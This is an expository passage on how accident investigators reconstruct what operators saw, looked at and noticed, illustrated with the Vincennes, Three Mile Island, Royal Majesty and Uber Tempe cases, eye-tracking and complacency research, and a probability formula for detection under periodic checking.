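| Identification supervisor | 7,800 feet, descending, at 445 knots around the time of firing | about 12,000 feet, climbing, at 380 knots |

The crew of USS Sides, another American ship nearby, also recalled the aircraft as climbing or at about 11,000 feet, and their captain had judged it no threat. The tapes are therefore very unlikely to have been wrong about the altitude.

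The most insistent reports of a descent came from a petty officer shouting ranges and altitudes over an internal circuit. General Crist, who reviewed the investigation, concluded that the petty officer could not have been reading them from his console, which would have shown the altitude rising steadily. Crist favoured two medical officers' explanation, "scenario fulfillment", in which a tired and frightened man who was sure he was facing an F-14 attack perceived what an attack would look like.

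Crist's explanation doesn't use two other clues in the report. The Vincennes first tracked the airliner as number 4474, which then changed to 4131. About two minutes before the ship fired, an operator called up 4474 for five seconds and got a different aircraft, 110 miles away at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. The identification supervisor remembered 445 knots, which is close to that aircraft's speed but faster than the airliner ever flew. Someone who called up the old number would have seen real data about the wrong aircraft. However, the altitude does not match, and the report records only one operator calling up 4474, who was not the man shouting.

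The other clue is that, according to the report, the system did not hold an altitude of 7,800 feet for the airliner until after the missile had hit it. Some of the crew may have seen 7,800 on their screens as the wreckage fell, and later remembered seeing it before the launch. That would explain some of the testimony in the table, but not why anyone reported a descent before the ship fired.

The tapes also did not record one important display. The identification supervisor reported seeing a military identification code on a separate indicator, which was probably why the crew decided that the aircraft was an F-14. The tapes contain only the airliner's civilian code. But readings on that indicator reached the main system only if the system matched them to a track, so the military code's absence from the tapes does not prove that he imagined it. The investigators thought the indicator might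 still have been set to the area around the airport, where it could have picked up a military aircraft.

The consoles showed the aircraft's altitude throughout, but it was easy to overlook. The four large screens that the captain and his senior officers relied on could not display altitude live. It appeared only on a small readout at each console, listed with the aircraft's course, speed, position and identification codes. The captain did not normally use his readout. His air warfare adviser had one directly in front of him and passed on the reports of a descent without checking them. Admiral Crowe, then the most senior American officer, suggested adding "ascending" or "descending" to the large screens.

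The reviewers disagreed about how much the mistake mattered. Crist thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal, while Crowe doubted that it would have settled the matter, because many other signs pointed to a threat and little time was left. Either way, the altitude was presented and within reach, so the case depends on the condition "looked at". The tapes can't show that directly, because nothing recorded where anyone was looking.

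### Three Mile Island

A display can work as its designers intended and still mislead the person reading it. On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened correctly to let off pressure but then failed to close. Cooling water escaped through it, and what should have been a minor incident became the worst accident in the history of American nuclear power. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) investigated why the operators did not realise what was happening.

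The control room had an indicator light for the valve. The President's Commission found that the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close the valve, not whether the valve had closed. The system sent the signal and the light changed, but the valve stayed open.

A video of the control panel would not have revealed this problem, because it would have shown only the light indicating a closed valve. An investigator would have needed the wiring diagram to learn what the light was connected to. For every indicator in a reconstruction, investigators need to trace the signal to its source to find out whether it measures the state of the equipment or only shows that a command was sent. A computer log has the same weakness if it records "valve closed" when the software issues the command.

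Design documents would not have been enough on their own either. Operators testified that a maintenance tag was hanging over one of the indicator lights for the emergency feedwater valves, which control a backup water supply, although the wiring diagram showed that light as available to everyone in the room. A shift supervisor also told the President's Commission that at least 52 alarms were always lit in the control room. With that many already lit, a new alarm would have stood out much less than you would expect from the drawings.

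The alarm printer posed a different problem because it lagged behind the alarms. Hanover College's *Three Mile Island*, a set of teaching notes, reports over 100 alarms in two minutes and a printer that took four seconds per item. It would have printed 30 items by the end of the two minutes, leaving at least 70 waiting. Printing those would have taken at least another 4 minutes 40 seconds, so an alarm that went off at the end of the second minute would not have appeared on paper until well into the seventh.

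The printout is useful to an investigator, who can read it from beginning to end, but it was far less useful to an operator waiting for the next line. Each alarm therefore belongs in the timeline's display row at the time it was printed.

The valve's position fails the condition "presented" because operators had no direct indication of it. They might still have worked out from other readings that the valve was open, and the Commission said that deficient training had left them unprepared for the situation. Information that operators got from the printer may fail a different condition, "in time to act on".

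### Royal Majesty

On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard, ran aground about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island. The ship was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) puts the damage and lost revenue at about $7 million.

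The cable to the satellite navigation antenna had come loose 52 minutes into the voyage, more than a day earlier. The receiver then switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, speed and heading. Dead reckoning doesn't account for wind or current, so the error in the estimate grew. The NTSB found that the autopilot was not programmed to detect the change, and it kept steering by the receiver's positions as if they came from satellites.

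The receiver did mark the change with a small status code, "SOL" (short for "solution"), which meant that it had no valid position from the satellites. The code is little help to someone who doesn't already know it, since "solution" sounds positive. The receiver also kept displaying a latitude and longitude, which looked just like a satellite position.

Investigators had to know how the Royal Majesty's receiver was set up to establish what it would have displayed. The NTSB explains that the model could switch to dead reckoning only if it had an optional interface box and somebody had selected a "hybrid" mode. This receiver had the box and was set to hybrid mode. An investigator using only the basic manual could have described a different display.

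The autopilot had an alarm for going off track, set to 200 metres. By the end the ship was off track by more than a hundred times that distance, but the alarm could not have detected this failure. It compared the receiver's position with one that the autopilot estimated from the ship's speed and heading. Once the receiver was dead reckoning from the same information, the two positions drifted together and continued to agree.

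In its finding of probable cause, the NTSB first named the officers' over-reliance on the automated bridge system. It also blamed the cruise line's training, the system's design, and weak international standards for training and design. In *On Your Watch*, Lützhöft and Dekker (2002) re-examined the grounding from the crew's point of view. They argue that automation changes people's work as well as taking over part of it. In their account, it creates new ways to go wrong and "shifts consequences of error further into the future". The loose cable fits this description well. A navigator plotting positions by hand would probably have noticed the lost signal at the next plot, whereas the automated bridge kept running smoothly for another day.

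"Over-reliance", like "complacency", can only be judged against a standard. Some evidence supports the NTSB's view. The ship carried a second navigation system, Loran-C, which used radio signals from land, and officers used it after the grounding to find the ship's position. If they had compared the two systems even once every few hours, they would have had several chances to find the error. Whether their failure to do so was unusual depends on what officers on similar ships normally did.

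Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal* also describes a cue outside the displays. Shortly before the grounding, a lookout reported "blue and white water dead ahead", and the second officer acknowledged the report but did nothing. Lützhöft and Dekker's approach helps explain why, since an officer who trusts the plotted position has no reason to expect shallow water. But the lookout's report was much plainer than three letters on a receiver, and whether the officer should have acted on it does not depend on the receiver's design.

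A finding about the status code has to be more cautious. The receiver's screen showed "SOL", and an officer could walk over and read it. It is doubtful that the failure was "distinguishable", because losing the satellite signal changed little more on the display than a short code, and the large numbers beside it looked as they normally did.

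## Finding out what the operator looked at and noticed

The Royal Majesty's receiver displayed "SOL" for more than a day, but nothing on the bridge recorded whether an officer ever looked at it. Even a perfect reconstruction of a display can't show whether the operator looked at the cue and understood it. Researchers can measure where people look quite accurately in a laboratory, but accident investigators usually have to infer it from cameras, clicks, phone records and interviews. They also have to allow for the possibility that an operator looked straight at the cue and didn't notice it.

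### How an eye tracker works

Most eye trackers shine infrared light on the eye and film it. The light makes a small reflection on the front of the eye. When the eye turns, this reflection moves much less than the pupil, so software can work out the direction of gaze from the distance between the reflection and the pupil. Because eyes differ in shape, each person first looks at several dots in known positions, and the software uses these to convert its measurements into points on the screen.

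The eye rests on one point (a fixation) and then jumps to another (a saccade). Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues count a fixation when the eye stays still for more than 200 milliseconds (*Same Scrutiny, More Time*, 2026). Other researchers use shorter minimums, so fixation counts from different studies may not be comparable. Researchers also divide the display into areas of interest, such as one instrument or one block of code, and add up the fixations in each.

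A good desktop eye tracker is accurate to about half a degree under laboratory conditions. On a screen 65 centimetres away, that is about 6 millimetres, or roughly one line of text, so the tracker can show which paragraph someone was reading but not reliably which line. From two metres away on a ship's bridge, the same error is about 17 millimetres, enough to confuse a short status code with the numbers beside it. Head movements, glasses and sunlight increase the error.

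An eye tracker records only the centre of gaze. People can notice a flashing light from the corner of the eye, so not fixating on it is weak evidence that they missed it. Not fixating on small text is much stronger evidence that they did not read it, because they have to look at it almost directly.

Most accidents leave no record of where the operator was looking because hardly anyone works with an eye tracker running. Each user has to calibrate the tracker, and workers who object to being filmed would probably object even more to a log of every glance.

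### Cameras, clicks and simulators

A camera facing the operator is the closest substitute. It can show whether a driver was looking at the road or at their lap, and for how long, but usually not which item on a screen they were reading.

Clicks and scrolling show what the operator brought onto the screen, but they are better evidence that something was not read than that it was. An operator who never opened a page cannot have read it there. If they did open it, the time it stayed open limits how much they could have read. At 240 words a minute, a person reads about 16 words in four seconds, so an operator who closed a 600-word warning after four seconds did not read most of it. But a page that stayed open for ten minutes may have been open while the operator was away from the screen.

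Investigators can also rebuild the display in a simulator and track the eyes of other people doing the same job. Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) used a similar method in *Pilots' Monitoring Strategies and Performance on Automated Flight Decks*, although they were not investigating a particular accident. Twenty experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots flew a one-hour scenario with several awkward automation events in a full simulator. The pilots looked at basic flight information such as speed and altitude far more than at indications of what the autopilot was doing. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected was active, or to notice when the autopilot changed mode by itself. Sometimes they looked at the mode display without working out what it meant for the aircraft.

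This study suggests that missing a mode change is common among experienced pilots, so a crew that missed one before a real accident was not necessarily unusually careless, even if it looks that way afterward. The study cannot show where a particular crew looked. Pilots in a simulator may also check more than they would on an ordinary flight, because they know that researchers are watching and probably expect trouble.

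### Looking without noticing

Radiologists provide some of the best evidence that looking is not enough. In *Visual Scanning, Pattern Recognition and Decision-Making in Pulmonary Nodule Detection* (1978), Kundel, Nodine and Carmody recorded radiologists' eye positions while they searched chest X-rays for nodules, small round spots that may be cancer. They sorted the missed nodules by how long the radiologist's eyes had spent on them:

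- In a search error, the eyes never came close enough to the nodule. These made up 30 per cent of the misses.
- In a recognition error, the eyes passed over it too briefly for the radiologist to recognise it. These made up 25 per cent.
- In a decision error, the eyes stayed on it long enough for recognition, but the radiologist still did not report it. These made up 45 per cent.

In about 70 per cent of the misses, the radiologist had looked at the nodule. The exact shares are uncertain because the study covered few misses, and the line between recognition and decision errors is a convention, which later researchers have often set at about one second of looking at the nodule. But an investigator who had only the gaze record and treated every look as a detection would have been wrong about most of these nodules.

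In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013), Drew, Võ and Wolfe tested whether radiologists notice an object they don't expect. They asked 24 experienced radiologists to look for lung nodules in five CT scans, each a stack of 100 to 500 images. In the last scan, a dark picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, faded in and out over five images. Twenty radiologists did not report seeing it. According to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked directly at it.

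Radiologists don't need to look for gorillas, so the experiment may exaggerate how much they miss in practice. But as *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* explains, their job normally includes reporting significant findings that they were not looking for. In *The Invisible Breast Cancer*, Williams and colleagues (2021) tested whether radiologists notice such findings. They asked 50 radiologists to check chest scans for lung cancer, the last of which also showed a 9.1-centimetre breast mass. Two thirds missed it. When the researchers asked 30 radiologists to look for a wider range of abnormalities, only 3 per cent missed the mass. The image was the same, so the difference came from what the radiologists were looking for.

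Drivers can similarly miss things even when their task is to look for hazards. *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation* describes an experiment in which people saw road scenes for 1.5 seconds and judged whether the scenes were safe. One in ten did not report a child running towards the road, and more than half did not report a person standing beside it.

An automated diagnosis can have a similar effect by giving people an answer before they look at the evidence. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey studied this with a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid diagnosed faults, and participants could open the readings to check its diagnoses. After a run of correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one. The computer logged which readings each person opened, so the researchers could compare them with the readings needed to expose the mistake.

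Some of those who followed the wrong diagnosis had not opened enough readings to check it, but others had opened every reading they needed. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012), Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch suggest that some people explain away readings that contradict the aid, while others look at them without taking them in. The log shows the same clicks in either case. An investigator who calls everyone in this position complacent will sometimes be wrong, because some of them checked as much as the task required.

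Khojah and colleagues measured the gaze of 32 software engineers from 20 organisations as they reviewed code that they thought a language model might have written. All of it was human-written, apart from faults the researchers had added. The researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional tool, CodeForgeAI, and rotated the labels so that some engineers saw a passage with a label and others saw it without one. Engineers spent more time fixating on labelled code, up to 60 per cent more when it was complex. The length of their saccades, which the researchers used as a measure of thoroughness, hardly changed.

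The study did not measure how many of the faults the engineers found, so it can't show whether the extra time helped. But Khojah and colleagues cite earlier work in which reviewers who looked at buggy code longer also found more bugs. Gaze is therefore useful evidence of noticing, but the evidence is much stronger if the person then says or does something that only makes sense if they noticed. Gaze measured while people supervise coding agents has the same limitation.

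### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crossing. Rafaela Vasquez was alone in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and the software, and to take over in an emergency.

The first evidence the public saw was misleading. In the video from the car's forward-facing camera, the road is almost black, and Herzberg becomes visible about two seconds before the impact. Fortune (2018) reported that, the day after the crash, Tempe's police chief said the collision would have been difficult to avoid in any mode because Herzberg "came from the shadows right into the roadway". When police released the video, CBS News wrote that the footage raised questions about whether the car could have stopped in time.

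But a camera can make a road look much darker than it does to a driver. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), investigators who went to the site at the same time of night could see considerably better than the video suggested. Four days after the crash, a police officer in dark clothes stood with a bicycle on Herzberg's likely path while another officer drove the crash car towards that spot at 5 mph. The driver could see the officer with the bicycle from 637 feet away.

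That test favored the conclusion that Vasquez should have seen Herzberg, because the officer knew that someone would be there and, at 5 mph, had more than a minute to look. It shows that darkness did not hide her, but not how soon an unsuspecting driver at 44 mph would have noticed her. The NTSB instead based its analysis on the shape of the road. The view was unobstructed from 5.6 seconds before impact onward, but the car was then still in a curve, where drivers do not usually look outside their own lanes. It left the curve 3.9 seconds before impact, about 243 feet away. By then Herzberg was entering the next lane, where an attentive driver would normally look.

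The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and respond. The lower figure seems to come from subtracting the 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop from the 3.9 seconds before impact. Vasquez's lawyers, Kratter and Morrison, do the same subtraction in *Defendant's Motion to Remand for a New Determination of Probable Cause* and get 1.8 seconds.

This understates the time available, because a braking car covers less ground than one travelling at full speed. At the braking rate that police measured, a car doing 44 mph stops in about 70 feet. The driver could therefore have travelled for about 2.7 seconds, covering 173 of the 243 feet, before braking hard. That is slightly longer than the 2.5 seconds American road designers commonly allow drivers to notice a hazard and start braking. Volvo's simulations also suggest that late braking could have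 worked. In them, the car's original emergency braking system, which Uber had disabled, started braking 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations of how she might have walked.

Uber's software gave Vasquez almost no help. It detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded her previous positions, so it failed to predict her path. It identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then by design delayed its response by one second to avoid reacting to false alarms. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, too late to meet the condition "in time to act on", so the only useful cue was the sight of Herzberg through the windscreen.

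Footage from a camera facing Vasquez shows where she was looking. The NTSB found that she was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads. In roughly the last three minutes she looked there 23 times. The final look began about 6 seconds before impact and lasted 5 seconds, so she looked up about one second before impact, too late to avoid the collision. A separate police analysis, reported by Good Morning America, found that her eyes were off the road for 6 minutes 47 seconds out of 22 minutes, or about 31 per cent. The two analyses cover different parts of the drive but give similar results.

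It is harder to establish what she was looking at, because the object was outside the camera's view. Records from the streaming service Hulu showed that her account had been playing a television show continuously from 9:16 to 9:59 pm, which covers the whole drive. Police wrote in their report that the crash would not have happened if she had not been distracted, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Uber autonomous-SUV driver streamed ‘The Voice’ just before deadly Arizona crash* (2018). The streaming record also needed checking, because Hulu at first sent police a different user's data, according to an article in the AI Incident Database.

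A streaming record can establish that a show was playing, but not that anyone was watching it. Kratter and Morrison say that Vasquez had two phones. According to them, the one near her knee was a work phone in a black case, and Uber required her to follow messages on it in the chat program Slack. They say the show was playing on her personal phone, which had a gold case, and that she was only listening to it, as Uber allowed. They also say the video shows her placing the black phone near her knee before the drive and picking up the gold one from the direction of the passenger seat afterwards.

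This account is plausible, but it doesn't match what Vasquez told the NTSB. She said her personal phone was in her purse, her work phone was on the passenger seat, and just before the crash she was using the tablet that controlled the driving software. The tablet's data show that she had not touched it for about 19 minutes. Comparing the times of the messages and her glances would be one way to test the Slack explanation. If few messages arrived during the 23 glances in the last three minutes, the explanation would be weaker, although she might have been checking for new ones.

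Either way, she was not looking at the road for five of the last six seconds. The dispute is over why she looked away, and it affects who bears responsibility, because reading messages that her employer required her to read is very different from watching television. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide, but in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Because of the plea, no trial jury heard the two accounts of the phones.

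The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's weak oversight and poor safety culture as contributing factors. In *Death By Uber 1*, a critique of the official reports, Green argues that this finding contradicts the NTSB's own analysis that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. In *Death By Uber 4*, he also objects to "automation complacency" as an explanation, because it places the fault in the person's head.

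He has a point about the missing standard. Uber had removed the second operator from its cars about five months earlier and rarely looked at the cabin videos. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, but it mostly checked videos after someone had reported a problem, so that number doesn't show how common phone use was. A random sample of videos from other operators on the same route would have been much more informative. If most of them also looked away for five seconds at a time, Vasquez's behaviour was ordinary, and Uber was relying on a safeguard that did not work.

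An attentive operator would probably have had time to prevent the crash or reduce its force. This isn't certain, because even someone watching the road might not have noticed an unexpected person in dark clothes quickly enough.

### Asking people what they saw and expected

Cameras and logs do not record what an operator expected to see. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times, and her lawyers say she never met anyone crossing illegally. But the NTSB reports that she and other operators said in interviews that they routinely encountered such pedestrians while operating the test cars. If what she said in the interview is accurate, she had reason to expect someone in the road at some point, though not necessarily on that lap.

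The critical decision method, which Gary Klein and colleagues developed in the 1980s from interviews with fire commanders, is a structured way to recover what a person expected during an incident. The person first describes the incident without interruption. The interviewer then goes back over it with them to build a timeline and mark the moments when their understanding changed or they chose between actions. For each of these moments, the interviewer asks in detail what the person saw and heard, what they were trying to do and what they thought would happen next. Finally, the interviewer asks "what if" questions, such as whether a less experienced colleague would have acted differently. The answers can help identify what knowledge a cue required, but they are speculation, and knowing the outcome can easily influence them.

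*Local rationality questions* (Roe, 2024) collects questions of this kind for healthcare investigations, drawing on Klein, Dekker and others. One is what the person would have told a colleague if they had to describe the situation at that point. This is a good question because it limits the answer to one moment and avoids asking why the person missed something. Others cover what information the person used, how they got it, and what made it hard to get. The answers may reveal that a cue was inaccessible. Roe also advises interviewers not to use the word "mistake" with staff.

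Replaying a recording can help operators remember details they otherwise wouldn't. The interviewer plays a video, ideally from the operator's own viewpoint, and pauses it to ask what they were thinking. If an eye tracker was running, the replay can also show where they were looking. But operators may notice something in the video that they missed at the time, such as an alarm, and sincerely remember having seen it then. It is therefore safer to get an account from memory first, then play the recording and keep both versions. The interviewer should also stop the video before the outcome becomes clear, though the operator will usually know it already.

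Knowing the outcome changes memory as well as judgement. In *I Knew It Would Happen* (1975), Fischhoff and Beyth asked students before President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union to estimate the chances of various events, and later asked them to recall their estimates. When students believed an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they had. An operator who says "I had a feeling something was wrong" may be making the same mistake, and an investigator who takes it literally will conclude that the operator noticed a warning and ignored it.

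Interviewers cannot remove this effect, but they can limit it by talking to people soon after the event, separately, and before they have read reports or heard colleagues' versions. They can also ask for details that a trace could confirm. "I checked the pressure and it was normal" can be tested if the system logged which page was open, while "I was keeping an eye on things" is too vague to check. People may also have legal reasons to leave things out. Vasquez told police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere", according to NHPR. It may have seemed that way to someone who had just looked up, but it isn't evidence of how visible Herzberg had been in the seconds before.

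When the operator has died, investigators can sometimes work out what the person expected from what they probably saw and heard. In 2003 the charter fishing boat Taki-Tooo capsized while crossing the rough water at the mouth of Tillamook Bay, Oregon, killing the captain and ten passengers. No recording survived. The captain's widow said that he had followed the marine forecasts the night before and that morning. He then waited at the crossing for about half an hour while other boats went ahead. The last boat to cross before his was about the same size, and he knew it well because he had once owned it. Investigators thought that its success might have encouraged him to try. This evidence helps explain his decision, but it can't show whether he saw the wave that capsized the boat in time to turn back.

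## Calculating the chance that normal checking would have caught the failure

Without a record of where an operator was looking, an investigator can still estimate the chance that normal checking would have caught the cue in time. The estimate depends on how long the cue was visible, how long it takes to act, how often people in that job look, and how often they recognise the cue when they do.

### Why operators have to sample

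People can read small text or the exact position of a needle only near the centre of their gaze, so an operator with several instruments has to look at them in turn. Researchers call this sampling, which means looking at a source of information at intervals instead of continuously. People may also have to alternate between watching and listening. Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966), in *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*, recall that astronomers once timed stars by watching them cross a line while listening to a clock tick. Each astronomer made a constant error, but the size of the error differed between astronomers. In 1822 Bessel suggested that some people took longer than others to switch from one sense to the other. Senders and colleagues treat attention as a single channel that deals with one demand at a time, and suspect that people who seem to do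 two things at once are often switching quickly between them.

Senders borrowed a theorem from communications engineering to work out how often an operator must look. A changing signal is a mixture of slow and fast waves, the fastest of which has frequency W. Someone who looks exactly once per cycle of that wave always catches it at the same point, so it seems not to move. Looking twice per cycle is enough to follow it and the slower waves, so the minimum checking rate is 2W. If the level in a tank can rise and fall no faster than once every ten minutes, the operator needs to look every five minutes.

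Each look also takes time, and a precise reading takes longer. The share of the operator's time that an instrument needs is its checking rate multiplied by the length of a look, and these shares add up. An instrument that needs a two-second look every 20 seconds takes 10 per cent of the operator's time, so nobody can keep up with eleven of them.

In an experiment published in 1964, Senders had five students watch four dials with randomly moving pointers for an hour a day over 30 days. The number of glances per second was close to 0.05 + 2.44W, a little above the predicted 2W. Later experiments with six dials fitted the theory less well. The rate was 0.18 + 0.61W, so people looked at the slowest dial about three times as often as they needed to and at the fastest about half as often as they needed to. Following all six dials would have taken 2.4 glances per second.

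Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter (2018), in *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited*, repeated the six-dial experiment with 86 people and a modern eye tracker, and found almost the same glance rates as the original. Participants had to press a key whenever a pointer crossed a mark. They caught about half of the crossings, and only 31 per cent on the slowest dial. The scoring was strict, since a press counted only if it came within half a second of the crossing. Still, participants knew what to look for, had nothing else to do, and watched for only 90 seconds at a time.

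The 2W rule is for someone who needs to follow every change in a signal. Most operators only need to know whether a value has gone outside its limits. Senders and colleagues propose that these operators should look again once the probability of a problem rises above a threshold, which depends on the burden of looking and the harm from missing a problem. They meant their theory for operators working at full capacity, and thought that underloaded operators would be harder to analyse. People who supervise reliable automation are often underloaded, so the theory is a less secure standard for them.

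### Missing signals while checking optimally

An operator with only one instrument to watch and no distractions should catch nearly everything. With several, one instrument may have to wait while the operator reads another, and a brief signal may disappear before the operator gets to it. Senders and colleagues analysed this as a queue and concluded that some signals will go undetected even if the operator follows the ideal schedule.

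In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to research on complacency. In a typical experiment, participants did manual tasks while an automated system handled something else, and researchers called them complacent if they missed the system's failures or were slow to detect them. Moray and Inagaki argued that even someone who checks optimally will miss some failures. To show complacency, a researcher has to work out the optimal checking rate and show that the person checked less often. Moray developed the argument in 2003, using "eutactic" for optimal checking and "scepticism" for checking too much.

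Aerossurance's *Complacency* quotes the argument that supposedly complacent behaviour "may rather be the fault of poor systems design". Eisma and colleagues' results support this. The same participants caught 53 per cent of the crossings when the fast dials were in the middle of the screen and 48 per cent when those dials were spread towards the edges.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, accept much of the objection. They too judge monitoring against a standard, and say that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. They also accept that it may be rational to neglect very reliable automation in favour of manual work. But complacency research no longer relies only on missed failures. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) found that operators who missed automation errors had looked less at the relevant part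 of the screen than those who caught them. This is good evidence that looking less contributes to misses, but it does not establish that those operators looked less than they should have, because the others may have been checking more than the task justified.

Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, tried to supply the missing standard by scoring the efficiency of different ways of dividing attention in a flight simulation. Participants whose automation was constantly reliable monitored it less efficiently than the model recommended, which is consistent with complacency. However, they became more efficient over time, when they should have become less efficient if growing trust had been making them careless.

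Other researchers have chosen tasks with an obvious standard, such as the life-support simulation described earlier, where a complete check meant opening a known set of readings. This works well when somebody has to verify a single diagnosis, but less well when an operator watches a control room for eight hours, because nobody can list in advance every check the job requires. Moray and Inagaki's argument still holds for accidents of that kind, and the investigator needs to estimate what a normal checker would have caught.

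### The basic formula

Suppose a cue is visible for D seconds, and the operator must finish responding before it disappears. If acting takes R seconds, a look is useful only during the first D − R seconds. The operator looks every T seconds, but the cue could appear at any point between two looks, so the wait until the next look is equally likely to be anything from zero to T. The chance that the next look comes in time is therefore (D − R)/T, or 1 if the useful window is longer than T. Multiplying by p, the chance of recognising the cue in one look, gives the chance of detection:

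chance of detection = p × (D − R)/T

If a cue is visible for 40 seconds and the response takes 15, the operator has 25 seconds to notice it. An operator who looks every 60 seconds has a 25/60 chance, or about 0.42, of looking during that time. If the chance of recognizing the cue on a look is 0.8, the chance of detection is 0.8 × 0.42, or about 0.33, so two out of three operators who check normally would fail to notice it in time.

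Sometimes the deadline for acting comes after the cue has gone, as when a message disappears a minute before the fault it reported does damage. The useful window is then D or, if shorter, the time from the cue's appearance to the deadline minus R. At the station, the walk to the platform limited the window to six minutes, so a traveller who looked up every 15 minutes had a 40 per cent chance of looking in time.

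The formula can also be used to calculate how strongly a miss suggests that an operator checks infrequently. Suppose half of all operators look every minute and the other half every three minutes. With the 40-second cue, the first group misses 67 per cent of the time and the second 89 per cent. Infrequent checkers then make up 57 per cent of the operators who miss the cue, compared with 50 per cent of all operators. This illustrates Moray and Inagaki's argument. A miss is much stronger evidence of infrequent checking when frequent checkers rarely miss. If the groups missed 5 per cent and 50 per cent of the time, 91 per cent of those who missed would be infrequent checkers.

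When the window is long enough for several looks, using p only once may understate the chance of detection. If the chance of recognition is 0.8 per look, two independent looks give a 96 per cent chance of detection. But repeated looks by the same person are often far from independent. The Royal Majesty's "SOL" code was on display for more than a day. If each look had an independent 2 per cent chance of success, the chance of detection over 100 looks would be 87 per cent. An officer who did not know what "SOL" meant on the first look would probably not have known on the hundredth, so the realistic figure could be much closer to 2 per cent.

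### Irregular checks

People rarely look at exact intervals. If looks come at random with an average gap of T, and each has an independent chance p of succeeding, the formula becomes:

chance of detection = 1 − *e*^(−p(D − R)/T)

Here *e* is about 2.718. The worked example now gives 0.28 instead of 0.33. Looks at random times are slightly less likely to catch the failure because some of them bunch together and leave long gaps elsewhere.

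If a camera or log recorded the actual gaps between checks, an investigator can use those instead of an average. For each gap, the investigator takes the length of the gap or of the useful window, whichever is shorter, then adds up these figures and divides by the total length of the gaps. Suppose an operator alternates between gaps of 10 seconds and 110 seconds. The average gap is still 60 seconds, but the chance that a check falls within a 25-second window is (10 + 25)/120, or 29 per cent, compared with 42 per cent for regular checks. Using only the average can therefore overstate the chance that a check would have fallen within the window.

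These calculations assume that the timing of looks is unrelated to the failure, which is often wrong. Eisma and colleagues found that people were two to three times as likely to be looking at a dial when its pointer was near the mark as when it was 45 degrees away. An operator who has seen a value drifting towards its limit will probably check it again sooner, so the formula would understate the chance of detection. When a failure creates extra work, the formula overstates it. If dealing with other alarms stretches the interval between looks from 60 to 120 seconds, the chance in the worked example falls to 17 per cent. For a loud alarm the interval hardly matters, because the sound brings the operator to the display.

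### Warnings that also appear when nothing is wrong

Even an operator who sees a warning may have little reason to act on it. Suppose an automated process fails once in 5,000 runs, and a warning appears in 90 per cent of the failures and 2 per cent of the harmless runs. An investigator who examines only failures will usually find the warning and may conclude that it was a reliable sign of failure.

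In 50,000 runs there will be about 10 failures, nine of them with the warning. The warning will also appear in 2 per cent of the 49,990 harmless runs, or about 1,000. An operator would therefore see it about 1,009 times, and only nine of those warnings, or 0.9 per cent, would come before a failure. An operator who dismissed the warning would be right 99 times out of 100, even though it raises the chance of failure from 0.02 per cent to 0.9 per cent.

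Whether the operator should investigate anyway depends on how long an investigation takes and how much harm the failure would do. If each investigation takes five minutes, the operator will spend a little over nine hours investigating for every failure that the warning reveals. That is worthwhile if the failure could cause a fatal crash, but not if it would only make an invoice late. If the warning appeared in only 0.1 per cent of harmless runs, 15 per cent of warnings would precede a failure, and ignoring one would be much harder to defend.

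In the detection formula, p must therefore be the chance that an operator who looks at the warning both recognises it and follows it up. If comparable operators recognise the warning on 80 per cent of looks but follow up only one in ten of those, p is 8 per cent. The worked example then gives a detection chance of about 3 per cent instead of 33 per cent.

### Where the numbers come from

The reconstructed displays show how long a cue was visible. The time needed to act must include the time to decide, and should be measured in tests with people who do not know what is about to happen. Logs, cameras or eye trackers can supply the normal checking interval, preferably from several people in the same job on uneventful days. Using only the interval of the operator under investigation would be circular, because an operator who never looked would always be judged to have had no chance of catching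 the failure.

Recognition is usually the hardest to measure, because it varies with the type of failure and with workload. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues, 2019), 96 people monitored several automated displays that were right 70, 85 or 95 per cent of the time. Participants failed to detect the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms, and did worse overall under high workload. So a detection rate measured with false alarms will be too high if the real system failed by not raising an alert.

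A detection rate from an experiment like this already includes the times when participants were looking elsewhere. Multiplying it by (D − R)/T would count those misses twice. The formula should use the success rate among people who looked at the cue, which may be well below 1, as it was for the radiologists who looked straight at nodules without reporting them.

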